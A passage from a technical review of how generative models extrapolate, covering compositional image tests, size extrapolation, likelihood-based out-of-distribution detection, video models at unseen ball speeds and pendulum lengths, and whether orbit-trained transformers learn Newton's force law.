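*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) directly tests autoregressive image models on new combinations of attributes. Each image showed a single shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute. A large blue triangle therefore differs from the nearest training example in one attribute, and a small blue triangle differs in two.

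Two autoregressive transformers were trained on the same images. One predicted tokens from a fixed list, and the other predicted the underlying vectors as continuous numbers, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A separate classifier checked whether each generated image had all three requested attributes.

| Model's output | Combinations seen in training | One attribute away | Two attributes away |
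|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a list | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Continuous numbers | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

Choosing one of the eight combinations at random would be correct 12.5% of the time, so the token model did worse than chance on the small blue triangle. It probably drew a familiar combination instead.

Both models were autoregressive, so the order of generation can't explain the gap between them. Farid and colleagues found a similar gap among models that fill in many parts of an image at once. They suspect that the all-or-nothing choice of a token makes it harder for a network to keep the attributes separate, but they have no direct evidence for this.

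The Amsterdam PixelCNN treats brightness levels as a list of separate options, without accounting for how similar they are. At one pixel, it assigned brightness 243 a thousand times the probability of 242, although the two are almost indistinguishable. A bell curve would have given them similar probabilities.

Four combinations are also very few to learn from. In the 2018 experiments, GANs and VAEs trained on 10 or 20 combinations produced almost no others, and they began to produce many new ones only at around 100. Still, the continuous model's 46.9% shows that even four can be enough for some success. Precise labels also mattered. When Farid and colleagues left out a tenth of the labels in training, even a diffusion model failed on several new combinations.

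### Squares that keep growing

Some visual tests take a quantity past its training range. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) used sequences of 20 images in which a white square steadily moved and grew or shrank. The squares were 3 to 13 pixels wide in training and 13 to 31 in the test. The rule, a constant change from one image to the next, was the same in both.

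The model was autoregressive over time but not within an image. An autoencoder compressed each image into ten numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next image's ten numbers from those of the earlier images. The decoder then drew the whole image at once, whereas PixelCNN has to build a square pixel by pixel. The network received the real earlier images rather than its own predictions, so errors could not accumulate.

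Without any adjustment, the mean squared error on the large squares was 0.0675, compared with about 0.12 for a black image. A correctly positioned square that was always 15 pixels wide would give roughly the same error as the network. This is consistent with the tendency of networks to shrink large objects towards familiar sizes, but the error alone can't prove that this network did so.

The repair was *temporal context normalisation*. For each of the ten numbers, it subtracts the average over the sequence and divides by the typical deviation from that average:

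$$\tilde z_t=\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If one of the numbers were the width of a growing square, successive widths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels would become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so would widths of 13, 19, 25 and 31. The network therefore receives familiar input and predicts a familiar continuation, which the system converts back to the original scale. This rescaling reduced the error to 0.0056. As with the pitch-dependent layers in speech, the researchers knew which property of the data should not matter and removed it.

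The success is less complete than the error suggests. The autoencoder had apparently trained on the larger squares too, since Webb and colleagues say that no part of the system had encountered objects outside the training range in their other tests, but don't say so for this one. The average and the deviation also come from the whole input sequence, so predictions of early images use some information from later ones.

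Their analogy test avoids the first problem. The network was given three images of squares and had to choose a fourth from seven options, so that the third and fourth differed in the same way as the first and second. It trained on small, dim squares in one corner and was tested on progressively larger and brighter ones elsewhere. With normalisation, accuracy was 99.1% in the training region, 77.0% in the next region and 61.6% in the furthest. Without it, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 23.9% and then to 16.7%, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing. The network with normalisation could therefore extend the relation to objects it had never encountered in any form, though with many errors. However, it only had to recognise the right image, which is easier than drawing it.

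### Why a model's own probability is a poor alarm

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to every image, but that probability does not reliably show whether the image lies outside the model's training range, where it may often fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained PixelCNN, a VAE and Glow (a network that turns images into noise by reversible steps) on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then showed each model photographs of house numbers. All three models rated these as more likely than the kind of photograph they had trained on.

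The paper reports Glow's results in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. An image has 3,072 values, so a house-number image needed about 3,300 fewer bits in total, and each bit fewer doubles the probability. Averaging five separately trained models made no difference.

This can happen even to a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet all heads occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are some 17 trillion sequences with ten tails. Anyone who saw 100 heads should suspect a different coin, but a model that had learned the coin perfectly would give that sequence its highest probability.

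House numbers are similar to the all-heads sequence because they vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs and are easier to predict, though their average colours are close. Nalisnick and colleagues found that an image of one uniform colour needed only 0.59 bits per value under Glow, and that fading photographs towards grey made them more likely. As expected, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified version of Glow, so the explanation is plausible but unproved for PixelCNN.

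A quantity can therefore fall outside its training range without lowering the probability the model assigns to the new images, as long as they are plainer than the old ones. The probability is a more useful warning of such a change when the change makes images harder to predict.

Other researchers looked for better ways to detect unfamiliar images. Nalisnick and colleagues report that one group reduced the problem by training the model to rate unrelated images as unlikely. Another group trained several models and used both the average of their ratings and how much the ratings disagreed. Later methods compare the model's ratings with those of a second model trained on corrupted images. Both models rate plain images highly, so the difference between their ratings depends more on the content. Training on unrelated images requires someone to choose those images in advance, and a choice that works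 for house numbers may not work for a familiar object at an unfamiliar size.

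## Videos of balls moving at unseen speeds

Speed in a video has a training range, as size does in an image and pitch in a recording. For a ball that nothing pushes or slows, the rule linking each frame to the earlier ones is even simpler than the rule for a pure tone. If *x*(*t*) is the ball's position in frame *t*, then

$$x(t+1)=2x(t)-x(t-1)$$

This is the tone formula with *c* fixed at 2 for every speed, whereas a tone's *c* depends on its pitch. A ball at 3.0 and then 3.2 will next be at 3.4, and a ball at 3.0 and then 3.6 will next be at 4.2. A model that had learned this rule from slow balls could predict fast ones without further training. A video model has a harder task because it receives pixels rather than positions, so it has to locate the ball, work out its next position and draw it there.

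In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards general simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a generator of similar design can discover the laws of motion from video alone. They trained their main models from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly which speeds the training data contained.

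### Three motions inside and outside the training range

The videos showed plain coloured balls. In one set a ball moved sideways at constant speed, in another it also fell under gravity, and in a third two balls collided head-on and bounced apart without losing energy. All the balls had the same density, so a ball's size revealed its mass. Each clip had 32 frames covering 3.2 seconds. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine every speed, and generated the rest.

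In training, the balls moved at 1 to 4 units a second in a world 10 units wide and had radii of 0.7 to 1.5. The out-of-range tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or both. The laws of motion stayed the same, so the models had to extend a learned relation to new speeds or sizes. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames and measured how far the balls' velocities were from the true ones. The table gives the average error for constant-speed motion after training on 3 million videos.

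| Source of the video | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 90 million parameters | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Model with 310 million parameters | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, further trained | 0.051 | 0.908 |
| The simulator itself | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The last row is the error of the measuring method, so the 310-million-parameter model was almost perfect inside the range. Scale helped there, since a model with 22 million parameters, trained on 30,000 videos, had a larger error of 0.022. Outside the range, scale made no consistent difference. The 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better. Errors for falling and colliding balls were also at least ten times as large outside the range as inside it.

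Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet videos, compresses each clip with an autoencoder. This autoencoder could compress and redraw the out-of-range clips with an error of only 0.011, so drawing fast balls was not the obstacle.

The error of 0.427 is an average over balls with an unfamiliar size, an unfamiliar speed or both. If these three groups were equally large and the speeds evenly spread, a model that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest speed in the training range, and made no other mistake, would have an error of about 0.7. The networks trained from scratch had a lower error, so they seem to have shifted unfamiliar speeds only part of the way towards that range.

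### Familiar objects in new combinations

In a separate test, Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, such as bars, jars and standing sticks, giving 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained a 456-million-parameter model on some or all of the others. Ten people then judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

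| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Even the six combinations included every pair of object types, so every object type and pair in the new scenes had already appeared in training. Model size also mattered. A 90-million-parameter model trained on all 60 combinations still produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

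The fast balls and the new scenes are both usually called "out-of-distribution", but scaling up the training data improved generalisation only for the scenes. Ten times as many combinations removed most of the implausible scenes, while a hundred times as many videos did not steadily reduce the error at unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

The comparison is imperfect. The judges went by their first impression, and a ball that moves slightly too slowly can look natural. The number of videos also rose with the number of combinations. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't vary the two separately.

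### Speeds missing from the middle

The researchers also removed speeds from inside the training range. When the training balls moved at either 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, the speed of a ball that started in between tended to drift towards one of those two ranges. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Putting some of the intermediate speeds back also helped, even though the number of videos stayed the same.

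For collisions, they removed square blocks from the grid of starting speeds for the two balls. The error stayed low in blocks surrounded by training data, but was large outside the convex hull of the training speeds. Balestriero and colleagues had found the convex hull of training images almost useless as a guide to performance. Here the hull was informative when drawn around the two speeds that govern the motion. It still isn't a reliable guide, because the model failed at a speed of 2.5, which lies inside the hull of the two separated groups.

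### Imitating a similar training video

Kang and colleagues argue that the errors occur because a model given an unfamiliar case imitates the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. A general bias towards the average training speed could also explain many of these errors, but it does not easily explain the results of one experiment.

A model trained on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 generated balls that moved too fast when tested on speeds of 1.0 to 2.5. Another model was trained on the same videos and their mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions. In some of its test videos, a slow ball moved right for the three given frames and then suddenly turned back. The average of the rightward and leftward velocities is zero, so a pull towards the average would have slowed these balls without reversing them.

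Yet the reversed video is not the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from one moving right at 2.5, and by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. If the model was imitating the most similar case, similarity must have depended on something other than velocity. The slowest balls moved only about 1.3 pixels per frame, so their direction may have been a weak cue.

Other experiments tested which attributes count most towards similarity. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model was given the opening frames of videos showing blue balls or red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned the blue balls into blue squares and the red squares into red balls. Pairwise comparisons ranked colour highest, followed by size, velocity and shape. When a pair of attributes conflicted with the training data, the model tended to keep the higher-ranked one and change the other.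 For instance, a slow blue ball sped up if all the blue balls in training had been fast. A control model trained only on red balls predicted the speeds accurately, which suggests that the conflict with colour caused the change.

The model completely failed many of these tests, which used new combinations. Its success with falling objects therefore depended on how many combinations the training data covered. When speed and size varied continuously, instead of taking only two values each, the model usually preserved both.

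The researchers suggest that the order reflects how many pixels have to change. Recolouring a ball changes its whole surface, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. They tested this with red rings and blue balls, because turning one shape into the other also changes many pixels. A blue ring then sometimes turned red and sometimes turned into a ball, which fits their explanation.

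### Whole clips and next frames

All these models were diffusion models, not autoregressive ones. They remove noise from all the missing frames in parallel, so every frame can influence every other.

The results therefore don't measure how accurately a next-frame predictor would continue a real video of a fast ball, or how much feeding back its own frames would add to the error. They do show that a model can train on millions of correct examples and be nearly perfect inside the training range without learning a rule that works outside it. Autoregressive models could fail in the same way, because even when a model predicts one frame at a time, a fast ball's speed is outside the training range in every window of frames.

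*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of generating video using the same type of network. The autoregressive version generates about four frames at a time, using diffusion within each group. The videos showed one or five balls bouncing around a box. The researchers measured how far the generated balls were from their true paths. They also measured a local error, which leaves out most of the drift that builds up over a clip. To calculate it, they started a simulator from the generated positions and velocities five frames earlier and compared its output with the generated video. The errors below are for clips of 49 frames.

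| Test | Whole clip together | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, local error | 0.246 | 0.220 |
| Five balls, local error | 1.055 | 0.739 |
| One ball, distance from true path | 1.417 | 0.471 |
| Five balls, distance from true path | 2.923 | 2.798 |

Diaz Chao and colleagues stress the local error, which differs much more with five balls. Each collision determines which collisions follow, so a model has to work them out in order. An autoregressive model does a new round of computation for each group of frames. Extra denoising steps do not help in the same way. The paper proves this for an ideal model, because a perfect denoiser could recover the entire clip in one step if the opening frames determine the future. In practice, going from 50 to 200 steps slightly increased the local error of a larger model, from 0.883 to 0.916.

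The single ball's path is more relevant to steady motion, and the autoregressive model's error on it was only a third as large. This experiment gives no reason to think autoregression makes simple motion harder to predict. But it varied the number of balls and the length of the clips, not the range of speeds, so it doesn't test whether autoregression helps a model extend the law to unseen speeds.

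### A step-by-step predictor at unseen speeds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Learning How the World Evolves*, using the same simulator as Kang and colleagues, with training speeds of 1 to 4 and test speeds from 0.05 to 6. Their network reduces each frame to a small set of positions and widths. One version predicts the change from each set to the next and feeds the result back as input, so it is autoregressive, although it predicts positions rather than pixels. The table gives its position error for constant-speed motion at two image sizes.

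| Method | 128 pixels, inside range | 128 pixels, outside | 256 pixels, inside range | 256 pixels, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip diffusion | 0.148 | 0.381 | 0.081 | 0.705 |
| Step-by-step prediction | 0.136 | 0.414 | 0.066 | 0.297 |
| Step-by-step with built-in motion | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

The plain step-by-step model also failed outside the training range, where its error was three to five times as large as at familiar speeds. Accumulated errors alone probably don't explain this, because the model did well over the same number of steps there. The step-by-step model did better than whole-clip diffusion on the larger images and slightly worse on the smaller ones. But the two models differ greatly in size and in how they represent a frame, and each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell from the table which way of generating video extends the law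 better.

The version in the last row has part of the law built in. It measures velocity *v* and acceleration *a* from the three given frames and updates each position *s* by fixed formulas:

$$a_{\text{new}}=a+f,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v+a_{\text{new}},\qquad s_{\text{new}}=s+v_{\text{new}}$$

The network supplies only *f*, the change in acceleration. When a ball moves at constant speed or falls freely, its acceleration is constant, so *f* should be 0, and the formulas then predict its motion correctly at any speed.

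Li, Liu and colleagues describe their system as the first video model to extrapolate learned dynamics, but for these two motions they supplied the law. Collisions are better evidence of learning, because the network has to produce the sudden change in velocity. After a collision, the network's position error was 0.063 inside the training range and 0.104 outside it, compared with 0.070 and 0.333 for whole-clip diffusion.

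Researchers can also supply the law through training. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes Phys-AR, which generates video as a sequence of tokens and receives rewards for physically correct motion, such as constant velocity. Good results at new speeds wouldn't show that such a model had learned the law from video alone.

### The same law in a different scene

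Commercial generators train on far more varied video, but they still make elementary mistakes in mechanics. *Apple-π* (2026) scored 11 models on 400 mechanics scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best video generator reached 0.473. That average includes tasks such as copying numbers from the first frame. The open generator Wan2.2, for example, scored 0.645 for copying the numbers but only 0.149 for generating the motion.

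In a more controlled test, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, kept the law and the starting position fixed and changed only the scene. They gave nine generators a still picture and a prompt, and collected over 5,000 videos. In some, a ball rolled from rest down a track towards a barrier. Conservation of energy gives its speed at height *h* after release from height *h*₀:

$$v^2=2g_{\text{eff}}(h_0-h)$$

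Here *g*ₑff is the effective acceleration due to gravity for a rolling ball. At *h*₀ the speed is 0, so the ball can't cross a higher barrier. The generated balls crossed 43 of 49 such barriers. They slowed briefly on the way up, but their speed depended mainly on the slope nearby and hardly on the total height they had gained or lost.

The requested clip length and the prompt's wording also changed the physics in the videos. Three of four models tested stretched the same motion to fit the clip, so gravity appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in a 3-second clip as in an 8-second one. A next-frame predictor that doesn't receive the clip's length couldn't stretch motion in this way. When the prompt said the ball would land in a tray, it nearly always did in six of seven models, often after bounces that would have sent a real ball elsewhere. A neutral prompt reduced the rate of landing in the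 tray by 33 to 96 percentage points. Tests that name the expected outcome can therefore make a generator's physics look much better than it is.

We can't tell from these failures how the generators handle values outside their training range, because we don't know which slopes and barriers their training videos contained.

### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, report much better results. They gave six pretrained video generators further training on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes. The training measured only how well the output matched the videos and included no physical law. A lamp's angle θ follows

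$$\ddot\theta+2\zeta\omega\dot\theta+\omega^2\sin\theta=-\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta,\qquad \omega^2=\frac{g}{L}$$

where *u* is the position of the ceiling, *L* the effective length of the pendulum and ζ a small amount of damping. The dots stand for rates of change over time. Each model generated two seconds at once and then continued from its own output, so it was autoregressive from one window to the next but not within a window.

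A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. Given two seconds of real swinging, five of the six models reproduced the effect. They also reproduced it when those two seconds were replaced with an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on its width, so they weren't just copying the period. Some training videos contained wide swings, so this is evidence that the models learned a small effect, not that they extended it to unseen conditions.

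Changing the pendulum's length tested extension more directly. The training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested 0.70 and 1.76. They calculated the length of a pendulum that would move like each generated swing. For three models, this length was always outside the training range on the correct side, and for a fourth it was in at least 33 of 36 cases. The most accurate model, a version of Wan2.2, had a median error of at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away, so imitating the nearest training video would have produced a larger error.

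Even these models made errors that could easily be misread as a failure to learn the law. When HunyuanVideo was given a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, it generated a lamp hanging motionless in the air, but it generated a normal swing when given two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position. The model could reproduce the law but had failed to infer the lamp's state from one picture. Errors also built up between windows. Across the six models, supplying real frames instead of generated ones removed 61 to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Brief events were harder to generate correctly. When a version of Wan2.2 was also trained to generate a block rocking on the floor, the block lost at most 31% of the rotational speed it should have lost on impact.

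The new pendulum lengths were only about 15% outside the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above it. Pretraining also seems to have been essential. Two models trained from scratch on the lamp videos had about half Wan's error on ordinary cases, but they extended the length correctly in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. The generators' pretraining data probably included swinging objects of many lengths, so the new lengths may have been outside the range of the lamp videos but within the range of the pretraining data. Stable Video Diffusion was also pretrained, yet it failed the test with fast and slow balls. One possible reason for the difference is that Li, Wang and colleagues froze the generators' original weights and trained only small additions, which may have preserved more of what the generators had already learned about motion.

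## Planetary orbits: continuing a curve or applying a force law

A planet's path is harder to continue than a free ball's, because its star's pull bends the path by an amount that depends on distance. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that a planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Isaac Newton later explained this motion by a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance. An autoregressive model trained on positions could learn to predict them from Kepler's curve or from Newton's force law, or it could learn neither method. Researchers disagree about which one transformers learn and what that implies for unfamiliar orbits.

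### Two ways to predict the next position

Kepler's method uses the history of the orbit. An ellipse with the star at a focus satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r}=A+B\cos\varphi+C\sin\varphi$$

where *r* is the planet's distance from the star and φ its direction. Three positions are enough to find *A*, *B* and *C*, and further positions average out errors. The timing of the positions gives the rate at which the planet sweeps out area, and so how far along the curve it will be at the next step. The method never uses the star's mass.

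Newton's method uses only the latest state, meaning the planet's position and velocity, which two successive positions supply approximately. If **r** is the planet's position relative to a star of mass *M*, *G* is the gravitational constant and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf r(t+1)\approx 2\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-1)-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r(t)}{|\mathbf r(t)|^3}$$

This is the formula for a ball moving at constant speed, with a last term added for gravity. In units where *GM* is 1, suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in 0.2 time units. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (0.960, 0.397). The gravity term subtracts (0.039, 0.008), which gives (0.921, 0.389), the correct position to three decimals.

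The two descriptions are closely related. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) recounts how Newton derived the inverse-square law from the orbit, using the area rule and the position of the focus. Conversely, an inverse-square force produces an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, depending on the body's initial position and velocity.

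Continuing a curve and applying a force law both predict a familiar elliptical orbit well, so good forecasts there can't show which method a model uses. The methods differ on new problems. A comet that passes the Sun only once follows a hyperbola, which no ellipse fits. A planet pulled by two stars follows neither curve, but applying Newton's law only requires adding a second force term.

### An accurate forecaster without a force law

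In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The orbits' semi-major axes (half the ellipse's longest diameter) ranged from 0.3 to 42 AU. The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another. The researchers gave the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide.

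On held-out solar systems, the model's R², the share of variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999 out of a possible 1. A high R² is easy to reach here, because planets move so little between steps that repeating the last position would score at least 0.998. But the model's mean squared error was about a six-thousandth of the error from repeating the last position, and still about a thousandth after 100 steps of closed-loop generation. The held-out systems came from the same distribution as the training systems, so these results show that the model generalised to new inputs.

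The researchers then *fine-tuned* the model, which means that they trained it further on a new task, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For the eight planets of our solar system they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

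$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ is the planet's mass and *m*₂ the star's. On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),\qquad F\propto\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right),\qquad F\propto\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$$

The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from an "oracle", a simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

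The search results suggest that no short formula fitted the transformer's predictions. This weaker conclusion seems safer than that of Vafa and colleagues, who conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A single fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and the samples were random draws from one test set, so if the predictions had followed any short formula, the search should have found roughly the same one each time, but it did not. The first formula above is practically constant at about 0.54, because planets in these data have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

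The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions don't reveal it, yet the force is proportional to it. The oracle received the mass directly, whereas the transformer could infer it only from two labelled forces in each test system. This can't explain the whole failure, because the predictions for our solar system were still poor after the researchers rescaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. The search then returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

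Three leading language models of 2025 did badly on a related task. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest, without saying what the numbers meant. A model that recognised an inverse-square law could have calculated the rest from just one of the ten known forces, because the force times *r*² is constant along an orbit.

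### The inductive bias probe

The force test concerns a single quantity. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It checks whether a model that learns a new task from a few examples treats two situations alike when their physical states are alike. For a planet and a star, the state consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses.

1. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 labelled examples. Within a dataset, every label was the same linear function of the state, and the function differed between datasets.
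2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. They gave all 100 copies the same new inputs and compared the outputs.

The similarity of two inputs is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb E_D\left[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\,\hat m_D(x_j)\big)\right]$$

Here *m̂*ᴅ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D*, ℓ measures the error, and *h* is a function that may convert one output into the other. For the orbits, *h* left the output unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference, so the similarity between two inputs is minus the average squared difference between each copy's outputs for them. Suppose three copies give 2, 5 and −1 for one input and 2, 4 and −1 for another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 0, so the similarity is −0.33. If the outputs for a third input are −3, 1 and 4, its similarity to the first is −22.

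An oracle that learns the same tasks directly from the state provides a reference value *I*\* for each pair. The score at each level of similarity is

$$\mathrm{IB}(\underline s,\overline s)=\mathbb E\left[\hat I(X_i,X_j)\ \middle|\ \underline s\le I^*(X_i,X_j)\le\overline s\right]$$

The measure averages the model's similarity over all pairs that are about equally similar for the oracle. If the model generalised by physical state, the two similarities would agree at every level. They did not agree for the orbit transformer, whose copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and also often gave different outputs when the states were very similar.

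The probe measures how well a model's learning transfers to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello, training five kinds of network to predict moves. Networks with better probe scores also did better at new tasks, such as determining which player had more pieces, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. When a network was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board, which is all that the network's original training required. A model trained only to forecast orbits may likewise be able to do so without computing the force.

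The paper uses "extrapolate" to mean predicting unlabelled cases from a few labelled ones, not extending a relation to unseen conditions. Neither the force test nor the probe tested orbits outside the training range. The solar system's planets fall within the range of the simulated ones, and for the symbolic regression the researchers chose the test states most similar to labelled ones.

### Three changes to the transformer

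In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the force law had not emerged and changed three things. They used simpler data, with one planet and one star per system and *GM* fixed at 1. The orbits ranged in size from 0.5 to 2 units and in *eccentricity* (0 for a circle, approaching 1 for a very elongated ellipse) from 0 to 0.8. Each sequence had 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart.

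The first change was to use continuous coordinates instead of bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. In the model of Vafa and colleagues, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. In experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. A model that predicts the next bin so accurately must still represent the bins' locations in some form, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the force. They acknowledge that the form may be nonlinear.

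Continuous coordinates caused a new problem. In closed-loop generation, small errors grew until the planet fell into its star or flew away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training but kept the true next position as the target:

$$L=\sum_i\left\|\mathbf r_{i+1}-f(\mathbf r_i+\sigma\boldsymbol\varepsilon_i,\dots,\mathbf r_0+\sigma\boldsymbol\varepsilon_0)\right\|^2$$

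Here *f* is the network, **ε** is random noise and σ sets its size. Training on slightly wrong histories teaches the model to correct errors, much as scheduled sampling does by feeding a model its own predictions. A noise level of 0.1 worked best. Continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size when the noise was well chosen, but otherwise they could do worse than bins on large training sets. This probably explains why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

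Even with both changes, the model learned ellipses rather than forces. The third change shortened the context, the stretch of history the transformer can use, from 100 positions to two. The researchers then tested how well a linear formula could predict physical quantities from the network's internal values. For the ellipse, these quantities were its two half-diameters and a vector along its long axis.

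| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context grew through intermediate lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network and the ellipse became easier. Since only the context length varied, this is good evidence that context length determines which description a network forms most clearly.

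The longer context also produced better forecasts. Two positions give a poor estimate of velocity when they contain errors. If each is off by 0.01, the estimated velocity is typically off by 0.07, or 7% for a circular orbit of radius 1. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

The Newtonian result needs two qualifications. First, a quantity that can be read from a network may not be one the network uses to make its prediction, an objection Vafa and colleagues raise against such readings in general. Second, the short context works only because every star has the same gravitational strength. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses differ tenfold, two positions do not determine the next one, and a model would need at least a third to infer the star's pull. The short context draws on knowledge of the law, as the pitch-dependent layers in speech do,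 although Liu and colleagues present it as a very general assumption.

They also suggest that a model with a force law would generalise much further than one that fits curves. They describe this as speculation, and none of their experiments tests it.

### Whether fine-tuning erases the force

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, give another explanation for the missing force law. They repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the transformer had learned. To avoid this, they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal values. They tested both fine-tuning and the linear formula on 50 sets of orbits from outside the pretraining distribution.

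| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear formula on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network, but the masses were as easy to read as before. A likely cause is that every star in the fine-tuning data had the mass of the Sun, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range of star masses. The network could fit the labels on such uniform data without keeping a general description of orbits.

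Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. On simulated supernovae, where the pretrained networks predicted badly, a linear formula estimated the gas's energy with an error of 140%, and full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the new task during the test.

Their results considerably weaken the claim that the orbit transformer had learned nothing about force, but are weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, no better than the figure for the long-context model that Liu and colleagues call only partly Newtonian. Symbolic regression found a formula with a 1/*r*² term, but also a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. Both groups may be right on their separate questions, because the network can contain a fair approximation to the force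 that ordinary fine-tuning fails to use.

### Angular momentum, and orbits with changed parameters

Researchers can also add physics to the training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of about the same size to predict binned positions and, as a side task, the planet's angular momentum:

$$L_z=\mu\,(x\,v_y-y\,v_x)$$

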